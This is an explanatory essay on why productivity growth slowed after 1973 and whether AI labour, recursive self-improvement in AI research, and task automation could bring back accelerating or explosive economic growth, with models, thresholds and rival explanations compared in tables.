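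Economists can recognise a great invention only by what follows it. If they treat slow growth as evidence that recent inventions are minor, the theory that minor inventions caused the slowdown cannot be proved wrong. The theory also gives little guidance about the future. Syverson points out that electricity and the combustion engine raised productivity in several waves, so computing might do so too. Gordon expected robots and AI to have a gradual effect, but since 2019 American productivity growth has been closer to its post-war average than to the 1% he measured for the decade before he wrote. A few good years do not refute him, but they show that it is risky to assume a slow decade will continue.

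### Services and an ageing population

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that some work is hard to do with fewer people. Customers will notice if a restaurant has only half its waiters, but they can't tell whether a laptop took half as much labour to make as last year's model. As Clancy explains in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, people who use services are often paying for a worker's attention, and no worker can give more than an hour of attention per hour of work.

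Productivity grows more slowly in restaurants than in factories, but restaurants must raise wages roughly in line with factories or their waiters will leave. Meals therefore become more expensive compared with laptops, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. If people keep eating out, services take up a growing share of spending, and average productivity growth falls even if no industry slows down. For example, if productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services, the average is 2% when spending is split equally between them, but 1.4% when services take 80%.

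Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2012) calculated that American productivity would have grown 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year faster between 1947 and 2010 if this shift had never happened. The shift was gradual and already under way during the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s, so it cannot explain a sudden drop in 1973. It explains even less of what has happened recently, because productivity no longer grows faster in goods production than in the rest of the economy. American manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.1% a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown by 0.3% a year since.

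In *Fully Grown* (2021), the economist Dietrich Vollrath combines the shift to services with ageing to try to explain why growth in American income per person fell from 2.25% a year between 1950 and 2000 to 1.00% between 2000 and 2016. He divides the fall as follows:

| Cause | Effect on growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Smaller families and ageing | −0.80 |
| Spending moving from goods to services | −0.20 |
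| Less movement of workers and business between firms | −0.15 |
| Fewer people moving to other parts of the country | −0.10 |
| Taxes, regulation, trade and inequality | 0 |
| Total | −1.25 |

The largest part of the slowdown reflects the baby boom, the surge in births after the Second World War. As those children grew up, the share of Americans with jobs rose, which added 0.45 percentage points a year to growth. The share then fell as they retired, subtracting 0.35 points a year. Vollrath considers most of the slowdown a sign of success, because couples chose smaller families as women's opportunities improved, and goods became so cheap that people could spend more on other things.

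Some of the fall in employment had little to do with age. The magazine Inside Story objects that the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 who were working or looking for work fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020. Without that fall, the workforce would have been 5% larger, which would have added about a quarter of a percentage point to growth each year over the 20 years. That is nearly a third of what Vollrath attributes to smaller families and ageing.

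An ageing population can slow growth in output per person without slowing growth in output per hour, as happened in Japan. Output per hour grew by similar amounts in Japan and the United States between 1989 and 2019, according to the British Academy's *Can we sustain progress and convergence in an ageing world*. But output per person rose by 56% in the United States and only 35% in Japan, where far more people had retired.

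None of this explains the slowdown after 1973, when demography was pushing income per person up because the baby boomers were starting work and more women were taking jobs. In Gordon's figures, growth in output per hour fell by 1.1 percentage points after 1970, but growth in output per person fell by only 0.7. The boomers may have contributed to the slowdown in output per hour. Vandenbroucke (2018), in *The Baby Boomers and the Productivity Slowdown*, points out that young workers have little experience or capital, so an influx of them slows growth in experience and capital per worker. This effect would have been temporary, since young workers gain experience.

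### Regulation and weaker competition

The United States introduced many environmental rules in the early 1970s, and economists soon suspected that they were slowing productivity growth. A factory that must clean its smoke needs extra workers and equipment, but cleaner air does not count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later explanations have focused on competition. In one model that Fernald and his colleagues describe, computers first let the most efficient companies expand into new markets. Eventually those companies compete with each other in every market, so they expect less profit from a new product and invest less in developing one.

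Vollrath (2020), in *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, finds little support for these explanations. He reports that states and industries with heavier regulation grew faster, if anything. Companies have raised prices further above their costs, but activity has also moved towards the industries where high markups are most common. Those industries produce more valuable goods, so growth would have been lower without the shift. His evidence covers the slowdown after 2000, and his comparisons would not detect a rule that holds back every state and industry at once. The model of competition also covers only recent decades, since it begins with the spread of computers.

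Evidence from several countries is more useful, because American rules should mostly affect America. Fernald and his colleagues found that slower TFP growth accounted for the slowdown after the mid-2000s in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. American TFP rose by 14% between 1995 and 2007 but by only 2% over the next 12 years. German and British TFP stayed roughly as far from the American level as before, as one would expect if ideas cross borders and new ones were arriving more slowly. Capital contributed more after 2007 than before in most of these countries, so a lack of investment did not cause the slowdown.

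National causes can still matter. TFP in Italy and Spain fell from 85% of the American level in 1995 to 70% by 2018, and many economists think that cheap credit after the introduction of the euro went to the wrong companies. TFP estimates are also rough, and those for German TFP growth between 1995 and 2007 range from 0.7% to 1.7% a year across five editions of the main European database. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues reviewed the research on five rich countries in *Why is Productivity slowing down?* (2021) and concluded that no single explanation accounts for the slowdown after 2005.

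The same is probably true of the slowdown after 1973. In a podcast quoted in The National Interest's *What We Can Learn From America's 1970s and 2000s Economic Slowdowns*, Syverson said that 1974 "seems to be special", but he had no clear idea why.

### How much of the missing acceleration these causes explain

Even a complete explanation of the American slowdown would account for only a small part of the gap between actual and hyperbolic growth. World output grew about 4.6-fold between 1973 and 2019. If American productivity growth had responded to that with a scale exponent B of 0.55, it would have risen from 2.7% a year to about 6.2%. It actually averaged 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, a shortfall of 4.7 points. The drop from 2.7% to 1.5% accounts for about a quarter of that shortfall, and the rise from 2.7% to 6.2% that didn't occur accounts for the rest.

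Growth had already stopped accelerating decades before 1973. Between 1920 and 1970, American inventors had cheap oil, and electricity and cars were still spreading. World output grew roughly fivefold. With the same B, that should have more than doubled the growth rate, but output per hour grew by close to 3% a year throughout. Removing everything that went wrong in the 1970s would therefore have restored fast, steady growth, but not acceleration.

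Growth at the frontier stopped accelerating somewhat later when measured by output per hour than by income per person. American productivity growth rose around 1920, while income per person had been growing fairly steadily since about 1900. The measures differ partly because people worked shorter hours as they became more productive. But 1920 was half a century before the oil shocks, and services and ageing mattered much less to the economy then. Nordhaus also found that a slowdown in the early 1900s was larger than the one in the 1970s. The fastest half-century of growth in American history followed it, so even a large slowdown can be temporary.

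Two of the causes could nevertheless have limited further acceleration. One is Baumol's effect, which gets stronger as productivity growth speeds up in the fastest-improving part of the economy. Suppose people always want goods and services in the same proportions, half of all workers produce each at first, and productivity grows by 10% a year in goods but only 1% in services. Overall productivity initially grows by 5.5% a year. After 25 years, about nine workers in ten are in services and growth is down to about 2%. After 50 years it is 1.1%. Overall growth ends up close to the rate in services, however fast productivity grows in goods.

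This limit depends on productivity in services continuing to grow slowly and on people being unwilling to replace services with goods. It also has not been the main obstacle so far. If it had been, productivity in goods would have kept accelerating while services held the average down, but Fernald and his colleagues found that productivity growth slowed in both manufacturing and services in the 2000s.

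Energy could have set a similar limit. If output had grown 6.5% a year, the hyperbola's rate for 2019, energy use would have had to double about every 16 years, even if output per unit of energy rose 2% a year. Nobody was building power stations and oil wells that fast, but demand was growing much more slowly and did not require it, so the record does not show whether supply could have kept up.

Whereas the other two theories treat hyperbolic growth as normal, Gordon suggests that the progress of the past 250 years may be a unique episode in human history. Growth would then have risen as the great inventions arrived and fallen once people had finished applying them, regardless of population. That would explain both the end of the acceleration and the later slowdown, but not why so many great inventions arrived so close together.

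## How AI labour could restore the link from output to ideas

If falling birth rates ended the acceleration, they did so by breaking the link in the ideas loop between extra output and extra people. AI could repair that link even if nobody has more children. Companies make AI systems and robots from chips, metal and electricity, so an economy that produces more can also produce more of them, which would let the supply of labour grow with output again.

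Davidson illustrates this with a deliberately extreme case in which Google announces robots that can do any job a person can do, for less money. The labour supply would then include both humans and AI, and anyone with money could add to it. He also describes the change in terms of capital. If a company keeps making and distributing laptops worldwide, output rises at first, but eventually the extra laptops are useless because nobody is free to use them. AI systems could replace both the laptop and its user, so building more of them would keep raising output.

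### Before 1880, since 1880 and with AI labour

Davidson compares three periods by what extra output leads to. The table below adds the condition for acceleration, λ/ρ > β, with λ = 1 and β = 3. It uses the same modern shares as before: 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. Land's share was higher in the farming economies before 1880, perhaps a third or more.

| Period | Extra output leads to | Inputs that output cannot enlarge | ρ | λ/ρ | Growth |
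|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | More people, who find more ideas | Land | 0.1 to 1/3 | 10 to 3 | Accelerates, unless ρ is as high as 1/3 |
| Since 1880 | Richer people, but no more of them | Land and human labour | 0.7 | 1.4 | Does not accelerate |
| AI does all work | More AI systems, which find more ideas | Land | 0.1 | 10 | Accelerates |

Ignoring land would lower ρ to 0.6 in the middle row, but λ/ρ would still be only about 1.7.

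If AI did all the work, the scale exponent B for output would be 0.7, about the same as in a modern economy where population still grew with output. Even so, an economy growing at 3% a year would take about 43 years to reach 30%.

Growth would probably jump before it accelerated, because machines can multiply as fast as factories can build them. Davidson shows how large the jump could be using a cautious model in which technology improves at a fixed rate g and the human workforce stays the same size. Output then grows at αg/(1 − α), where α is the share of output due to machines. When α is 0.4, output grows at two-thirds of g. If machines took over all human work and land kept a share of 0.1, α would be 0.9 and output would grow at nine times g. In Hanson's more detailed 2001 model, computers become twice as productive every two years, and fully automating labour raises annual growth from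 4.3% to 45%.

The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in a review of research on AI and growth that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

Growth this fast would require very productive machines. Suppose an economy reinvests a quarter of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year. For its stock of machines to grow by 30% a year, the machines must produce 1.4 times their own value annually. A rich country's capital today is worth several years of output, so it produces well under half its own value in a year.

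### How much human work AI would have to do

Growth can accelerate before AI takes over every job. If AI takes over tasks that earn a quarter of all wages, human labour's share of output falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and ρ falls from 0.7 to 0.55. With β at 3, growth accelerates once ρ drops below a third, which happens when AI does about 61% of human work.

Automation also raises growth before that point. On a steady path, technology grows λ/β times as fast as output, and output grows at

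g = h·n / (ρ − λ/β)

where h is human labour's remaining share of output and n is the growth rate of the human workforce. As ρ falls towards λ/β, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and growth becomes very fast. The table sets n at 1% a year.

| Share of human work that AI does | ρ | λ/ρ | Long-run growth of output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.6% |
| 25% | 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.1% |
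| 50% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 4.5% |
| 55% | 0.37 | 2.7 | 7.4% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4.0 | Accelerates |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10.0 | Accelerates |

Automating the first quarter of human work adds only half a percentage point to growth, but raising the automated share from 50% to 55% adds almost three points. Slow growth while AI does a modest share of the work is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the work. If the human workforce stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero at every level of automation below the threshold.

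If β is 2, growth accelerates once AI does a third of human work, but if β is 5, AI has to do five-sixths of it. The dispute over whether ideas have become harder to find therefore matters more for predicting AI's effect on growth than for explaining the past, where any β between about 1.4 and 10 leads to the same conclusion.

Davidson also gives a stricter test. The condition λ/ρ > β assumes that output can buy all the research effort it needs, but research may need people as much as production does. If research depends on human labour and other fixed inputs to the same extent as production, the condition becomes

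λ(1 − ρ)/ρ > β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, growth now accelerates only if ρ is below a quarter, which means AI would have to do more than 75% of human work, in research as well as in production. Davidson states the same threshold in terms of capital, whose share of income would have to rise from about 40% to more than 75%. In 2021 he thought this unlikely within two decades on current trends, but possible by the end of the century.

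Automating only research or only production has a weaker effect than automating both. If machines can fully replace people in research but production still depends on human workers, growth in Davidson's model accelerates only if β is below 1, because more ideas make each worker more productive but don't increase the number of workers. If machines can fully replace people only in production, growth rises but does not keep accelerating unless production no longer depends on land and other natural resources. If machines can replace people in both, the model meets the condition for accelerating growth, with 9 on the left-hand side and 3 on the right.

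### Assumptions behind the threshold

These calculations keep the shares of output fixed however abundant AI labour becomes. In practice, Baumol's cost disease could shift spending towards tasks that are hard to automate, which would raise human labour's share again, along with ρ.

They also assume that research speeds up as soon as somebody pays for more of it. A company can rent more computing power in an afternoon, but testing a new drug or crop means waiting for patients to respond or plants to grow. If such waiting makes up much of research, λ will be lower for AI researchers than for people, because the additional researchers would have to wait for the same results.

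A more basic assumption is that semi-endogenous growth theory is right. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post, warns that people who write about AI and growth may rely on this theory too much, partly because its main proponent, Charles Jones, happens to have a long-standing interest in AI. The falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured for individual products also fits a rival theory, in which companies replace a product once it becomes too hard to improve. In that theory, the number of products grows with the population. If it also grew with the number of AI workers, they might spread across more products instead of speeding up progress on each one.

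Davidson argues that growth should accelerate again if AI makes labour accumulable, because it accelerated when labour was last accumulable, before 1880. This argument is persuasive only if the ideas loop caused the earlier acceleration, and the ancient population figures cannot establish that it did. But the models he uses for AI were mostly built to explain growth since 1900, and they predict faster growth once machines can replace people, whatever happened in ancient times.

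### The loop inside AI research

AI companies also use AI to improve AI. This narrower loop could accelerate without the rest of the economy growing first. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion".

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists usually model it. They take Jones's equation for new ideas but let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available for research, the amount of AI labour is

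L = C · A

Putting this into the equation for ideas gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, efficiency improves at an accelerating rate when λ is greater than β. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the next 1% improvement takes 41% more work than it did before the doubling, so progress speeds up by 41%. If β is 1.5, it takes 2.8 times as much work, so progress slows by 29%.

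The loop would fade quickly if β were about 3, the value measured for the whole economy. It can accelerate only if β is much lower for AI software.

There are good reasons to think that β is lower for AI software than for the whole economy. The figure for the whole economy averages very different fields, from crops, where β is mostly between 4 and 7, to chips, where it is 0.2. AI software is also a young field, so researchers may not have found most of the easy improvements yet. And a technology that improves very quickly can have a low β even if it needs many more researchers every year, as chips did.

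*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which means software efficiency has roughly tripled every year. If progress is steady, β/λ equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of efficiency, so the loop accelerates if efficiency has been growing faster than research effort.

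The result depends on what counts as research effort. If only people count, and their number has grown by 50% a year, β/λ is about 0.4 and the loop accelerates strongly. But AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. According to the same article, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which means it has slightly more than tripled each year. If research effort has grown as fast as that stock, β/λ is about 1.1 and the loop slows down. This calculation is too rough to settle whether software could take off by itself, but it shows why people who agree about the speed of past progress can disagree about that question.

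Software can become more efficient without becoming more intelligent. Ord calls the process in this model an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He considers it a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where it can't. A rapid rise in software efficiency (A) could therefore produce vast numbers of AI programmers without producing AI that can do most of the work in the economy.

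### Software, chips and the wider economy together

The loop inside AI research operates with a fixed amount of computing power, but a growing economy would buy more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the loop to include this effect. More capable AI raises output, some of which pays for computing power to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Economic growth also generates more training data. The same loop can operate within a single company, with its revenue in place of world output.

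In 2021 Davidson estimated a more than one-in-three chance that robots able to do every job would lead to explosive growth. Davidson's report drew on forecasts of when human-level AI might arrive, such as a roughly 70% chance by 2080. In 2023 *Explosive growth from AI automation* concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times faster, but that nobody should be highly confident of this. Neither estimate reflects later developments. Leading AI companies now use AI in their own research, and newer work examines what happens when AI does part of the work in each field.

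*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single technology of the earlier models with several fields of research that help each other. Better chips make research on software faster, for example, and better software can help engineers design chips. Growth accelerates if these technological links and the economic loop from output back to research are together strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

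The result depends on labour's share of the economy, the share of tasks that AI does in each field, and how quickly research gets harder in each field. For the last, Davidson and his co-authors used estimates from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of progress in language models. Their main results are as follows.

| Tasks that AI does | Result |
|---|---|
| 8% in every field | Steady growth of output doubles |
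| 13% in every field | Growth begins to accelerate |
| All software research and 5% elsewhere | Output reaches infinity within six years |

The 13% threshold is far lower than Davidson's earlier one. If labour earns 60% of income, automating 13% of its tasks raises capital's share from 40% to about 48%. In 2021, he thought capital's share had to pass 75%.

Chips probably account for much of the difference. The earlier models have only one technology, whereas in this one chips can keep improving with little extra research because their β is so low. AI labour runs on chips, so as they improve, the same money buys more AI workers.

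The simple model from earlier shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that AI does a share f of human work, so that AI labour's share of output is 0.6f, and that better chips increase the amount of AI labour in proportion. Growth then accelerates if

λ/β + 0.6f · λ/β_c > ρ

where β_c is the difficulty of finding improvements to chips. Without the middle term, this is the original condition written another way, and AI has to do 61% of human work. With β_c at 0.2, the threshold falls to about 10%. Davidson and his co-authors used a more complete model, but the simple one gives a figure close to their 13%.

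The weakest part of the case for a low threshold is the assumption that shares stay fixed. Under this assumption, AI labour keeps its share of output even after chips have become thousands of times better, so each further improvement is as valuable to the economy as the last. The record since 1970 gives some reason to doubt this. Computers took over much of the work of clerks and typists while chips improved rapidly, yet growth did not accelerate. Either the share of work that computers did was still below the threshold, or their share of output shrank as they became cheaper.

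Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their main calculation rules out this second possibility. They also analyse a version in which slow human tasks hold back the rest of the economy. In that version, they find that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation matters as much as its extent.

In their model, automating a task in chip research does several times as much to bring about acceleration as automating a task in the production of final goods, because chip research has run into such mild diminishing returns. The economy could therefore cross the threshold with AI doing only a small share of all work, if that share included most of the work on chips and software.

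Explosive growth could still be far off after an economy crosses the threshold. An economy that grows by 3% a year with a B of 0.1 would take more than 300 years to reach infinity. The six-year result comes from a much stronger loop, in which AI does all software research. This rough calculation leaves out slow human tasks, and Davidson and his co-authors describe it as illustrative. They present their results as evidence that explosive growth is possible, but stress that difficulty building enough computing power could still prevent or delay it.

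### How long one round of the loop takes

Like the hyperbola, these models leave out delays, but real improvements take time because engineers have to train a new model or build a new chip factory. Ord calls the time each round of such a loop takes the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. He finds that it determines whether growth can head towards infinity at a finite date.

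If each round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can be very fast but never infinite, as in the earlier sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806.

A vertical line becomes possible only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If they take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total never exceeds two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and a quarter of a year, the total keeps growing without limit, and there is no vertical line. Ord proves that growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

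- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time
- the gains from all the rounds add up without limit

The growth curve can become vertical only if the rounds shorten fast enough, however large the gain in each round. If they do, adding the same amount each time is sufficient.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a hypothetical case in which AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and runs on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

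If no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to make new chips, the first three doublings still take three and a half years. Two more fit into the next six months, so after four years computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on their speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase that is still far faster than any growth in economic history.

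Ord thinks it very likely that each round of AI improvement has some minimum length. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those gains will soon run out if nothing else about the system changes. He thinks an intelligence explosion might therefore go through several phases. Progress would first be exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds reached their minimum length, and finally level off near some limit on what AI can do.

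Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever approaching a vertical line, even if each improvement has an immediate effect. Ord gives the example

dA/dt = A · log(A)

The growth rate here is log(A), which rises without limit but very slowly. When A increases from a thousand to a million, the growth rate only doubles. Lee's 1988 model of population and technology behaves similarly. The hyperbolic equation leaves out the possibility of such slow acceleration.

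Forecasters therefore cannot tell from rising growth rates alone that AI capabilities would reach infinity at a finite date. If capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, they would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than growth rates.

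Each round of the old ideas loop included raising children, and a human generation lasts about 29 years. Population growth accelerated because better technology allowed more children to survive, so the population grew by more in each generation than in the last, but generations did not become shorter. Ord's result implies that such a loop could never have reached infinity, however closely its early stages followed a hyperbola.

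AI labour would replace those 29 years with the time it takes to build chips and train models. A population that doubles once per human generation grows by about 2.4% a year. If each round took two years and doubled both AI labour and output, growth would be 41% a year. Explosive growth, at 30% a year, requires a doubling only every two years and eight months, so rounds would not have to become any shorter than that. Ord's result is therefore a strong objection to the infinity in the six-year simulation, but a weak one to explosive growth.

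## What the rival explanations imply for growth under AI

If falling birth rates ended the acceleration, AI that can do most human work should restart it, because AI labour would grow with output as population once did. If, as the rival explanations hold, something other than a shortage of people limits growth, such AI may raise output a great deal without making growth accelerate for long.

### If ideas keep getting harder to find

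The growing difficulty of finding new ideas does little to stop growth once machines do all the work. In the simple model, with land's share at 0.1, growth accelerates as long as β is below 10. Output rises as the tenth power of technology, because better technology also lets the economy build more machines, so a 26% improvement in technology is enough to raise output tenfold. For the acceleration to end before output rises tenfold, β would have to climb from 3 to more than 10 before technology had improved by 26%. American TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s without any steady rise in β.

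β could still rise without limit. As Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out, this would happen if only a finite number of useful technologies exist. Technology would then approach a ceiling, and with land fixed, output would level off too, however many AI researchers were at work. Nobody knows how high that ceiling is, so this explanation predicts a burst of growth that eventually fades, but not how large the burst would be.

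The difficulty of ideas matters more if AI takes over research while production still needs people. The loop then accelerates only if β is below 1, but progress could be fast for a while even if β is higher. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world now. The total capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months. If the number of researchers kept doubling at that pace and λ was 1, technology would double every 30 months with β at 3, and every 100 months with β at 10. When technology grows at 1% a year, it takes about 70 years to double.

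Chips could not multiply that fast for long unless output also grew, because somebody has to pay for them. Waiting for experiments could also limit the speed of progress, no matter how many researchers there are. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, gives the example of an AI system that needs a larger particle collider to test its theories and has to wait years for somebody to build it.

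Output could even grow quickly for some time without any new ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that AI workers could multiply fast enough to raise output by 30% a year if each cost at most about $15,000 and the economy saved 20% of its output. Enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly that much in 2023. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and if the true figure is ten times the one assumed, AI workers would be too expensive at 2023 prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

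### The tasks that are hardest to improve

The shift of spending to services has slowed growth only a little so far, but it would matter much more if AI made almost everything else cheap. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply Baumol's cost disease to automation. In their model, output requires many tasks, only some of which machines can do.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks must go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of even one task would let output rise without limit. Aghion and his colleagues assume that σ is below 1, so in their model a shortage of any task holds back the whole economy.

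When σ is one-half and all tasks are equally important, the model reduces to

1/Y = the average of 1/Y_i over all tasks

where Y is output and Y_i is the amount of task i that the economy does. Suppose there are ten tasks and the economy does one unit of each, so output is 1. AI then makes nine of the tasks almost free. The economy can do as much of them as it likes, so 1/Y_i for each of the nine falls almost to zero. The average of the ten numbers is now 1/10, and output is 10.

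The workers whom AI replaced can also move to the tenth task. Ten times as many people then do that task, and output reaches 100. Further progress in the other nine tasks cannot raise output above 100.

More generally, if AI makes a share f of tasks free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay where they are. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ). With f at 90%, the gains are as follows.

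| σ | Rise in output if workers stay | Rise in output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.67 | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |

A limited gain can still produce very fast growth for a time. A tenfold rise in output would mean growth of 26% a year if it took ten years, or 8% a year if it took 30. Afterwards, output per person would grow only as fast as people got better at the tenth task.

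Economists disagree about σ, and small differences in it matter a great deal. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that output would quadruple. The formula for workers who stay where they are gives Jones's figure if σ is about 0.37 and Davidson's if σ is two-thirds. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for American data, but this measures how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole, and the σ between tasks could be lower.

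Jones also doubts that automating a task always lets people do more of it. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but doubling the number of self-driving cars in a city will not get anybody to work faster and may worsen traffic. Large gains would require inventing a much faster way to travel.

The task model offers another explanation for steady growth at the frontier. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is one-half, workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and output per person grows by about 2% a year as long as investment in machines keeps up. For output per person to grow by 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year.

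Charles Jones (another of the 2017 model's authors) and Tonetti used a version of this model to simulate future growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They asked ChatGPT which essential tasks machines had taken over since the middle of the 20th century, and set σ at 0.3. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

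ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation has happened are a weak foundation for these figures. They imply that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, but if automation was really half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The speed of future automation is also in dispute. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's analysis but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to happen sooner.

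The last tasks to be automated matter most. If σ is one-half and workers move freely, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23%, but raising the automated share from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Automating the final tenth removes the limit. Steady automation would therefore have little effect on growth for a long time and then a very large one.

Humans may keep doing some tasks because people prefer it that way. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, religious services and the supervision of AI as possible examples. The need for supervision could seriously limit growth if AI systems remain unreliable. If a quarter of all tasks still needed people and σ were a third, automating everything else would raise output only eightfold.

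### Energy, materials and regulation

AI labour would not by itself supply more energy or land, and governments could restrict the use of AI. If output grew by 30% a year and output per unit of energy rose by 2% a year, energy use would have to double about every three years.

The physical limits are still far away. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which concludes that the world economy could grow about 100-fold before running out of energy or land, even without using them more efficiently. At 30% a year, that would take almost 18 years.

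The more immediate difficulty is how quickly companies can build. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years, and explosive growth would require building roughly twice as fast as that. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that planned American data-centre projects will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. That is a larger share than canals, railways or highways took during their investment booms. He considers electricity, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips.

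Natural resources now account for less than 5% of output. If nothing can replace them, their share will rise in the longer run as machines multiply, until growth depends on using resources more efficiently. With λ below β, growth would then slow even if AI did all the work. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because the resource share starts so low.

Regulation could take effect much sooner. Benjamin Jones expects pilots, doctors, lawyers and the owners of existing equipment to resist technology that makes their skills or property worthless. Davidson accepts that this could cause long delays but doubts that it would prevent explosive growth permanently. If one region let AI automate its economy, others would have to do the same or that region would come to dominate world output.

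Britain's failure to keep its industrial technology at home supports Davidson's argument. The government banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints for decades, and by the 1840s it had given up. Nuclear power is a less encouraging precedent, since many countries have restricted it for decades. *Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that the economic and military rewards of AI would be so large that it will be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite international controls.

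### If growth comes in jumps

If growth rose in a few separate jumps, the acceleration ended because most of the world had completed the last jump. AI could start another, but past jumps are weak evidence of how large it would be. Davidson argued that since growth had once risen tenfold, from about 0.3% to 3% a year, another tenfold rise to 30% was not out of the question. Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends on how far back one looks. If growth was 0.03% at some earlier time, it has since risen 100-fold, and the same reasoning would give 300%. In his view, history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

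Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss growth of 3% a year, since growth had never risen by more than a fraction of a percentage point. This is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but not a reason to expect it. Growth has jumped only two or three times before, and the data are poor for all but the most recent jump, so nobody can estimate the size of the next one.

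A jump in growth may also be temporary. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, relies on Philippon's finding that productivity rises by constant amounts and predicts that AI will increase the yearly amount. If productivity is 100 and AI raises its yearly gain from 1 to 3, growth jumps from 1% to 3%, but after 50 years productivity is 250 and growth has fallen to 1.2%. If AI turns out to be another great invention, Gordon's theory also implies that fast growth will last only until people have finished applying it.

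The table compares what each explanation implies if AI can do most human work.

| Explanation | What ended the acceleration | What AI would have to change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling birth rates | More output no longer led to more people | Replace people in both production and research | Accelerating growth, possibly above 30% a year |
| Harder ideas | β rose too far for extra research to make up for it | Increase research effort faster than ideas get harder | A burst of growth that fades if β keeps rising |
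| Slow-growing services | Spending moved to tasks that were hard to improve | Automate nearly all the remaining tasks | A large but limited gain, and acceleration only if no essential task still needs people |
| Energy, materials and regulation | Supplies or rules held back new technology | Nothing that AI labour changes by itself | Growth at the pace of building and permits |
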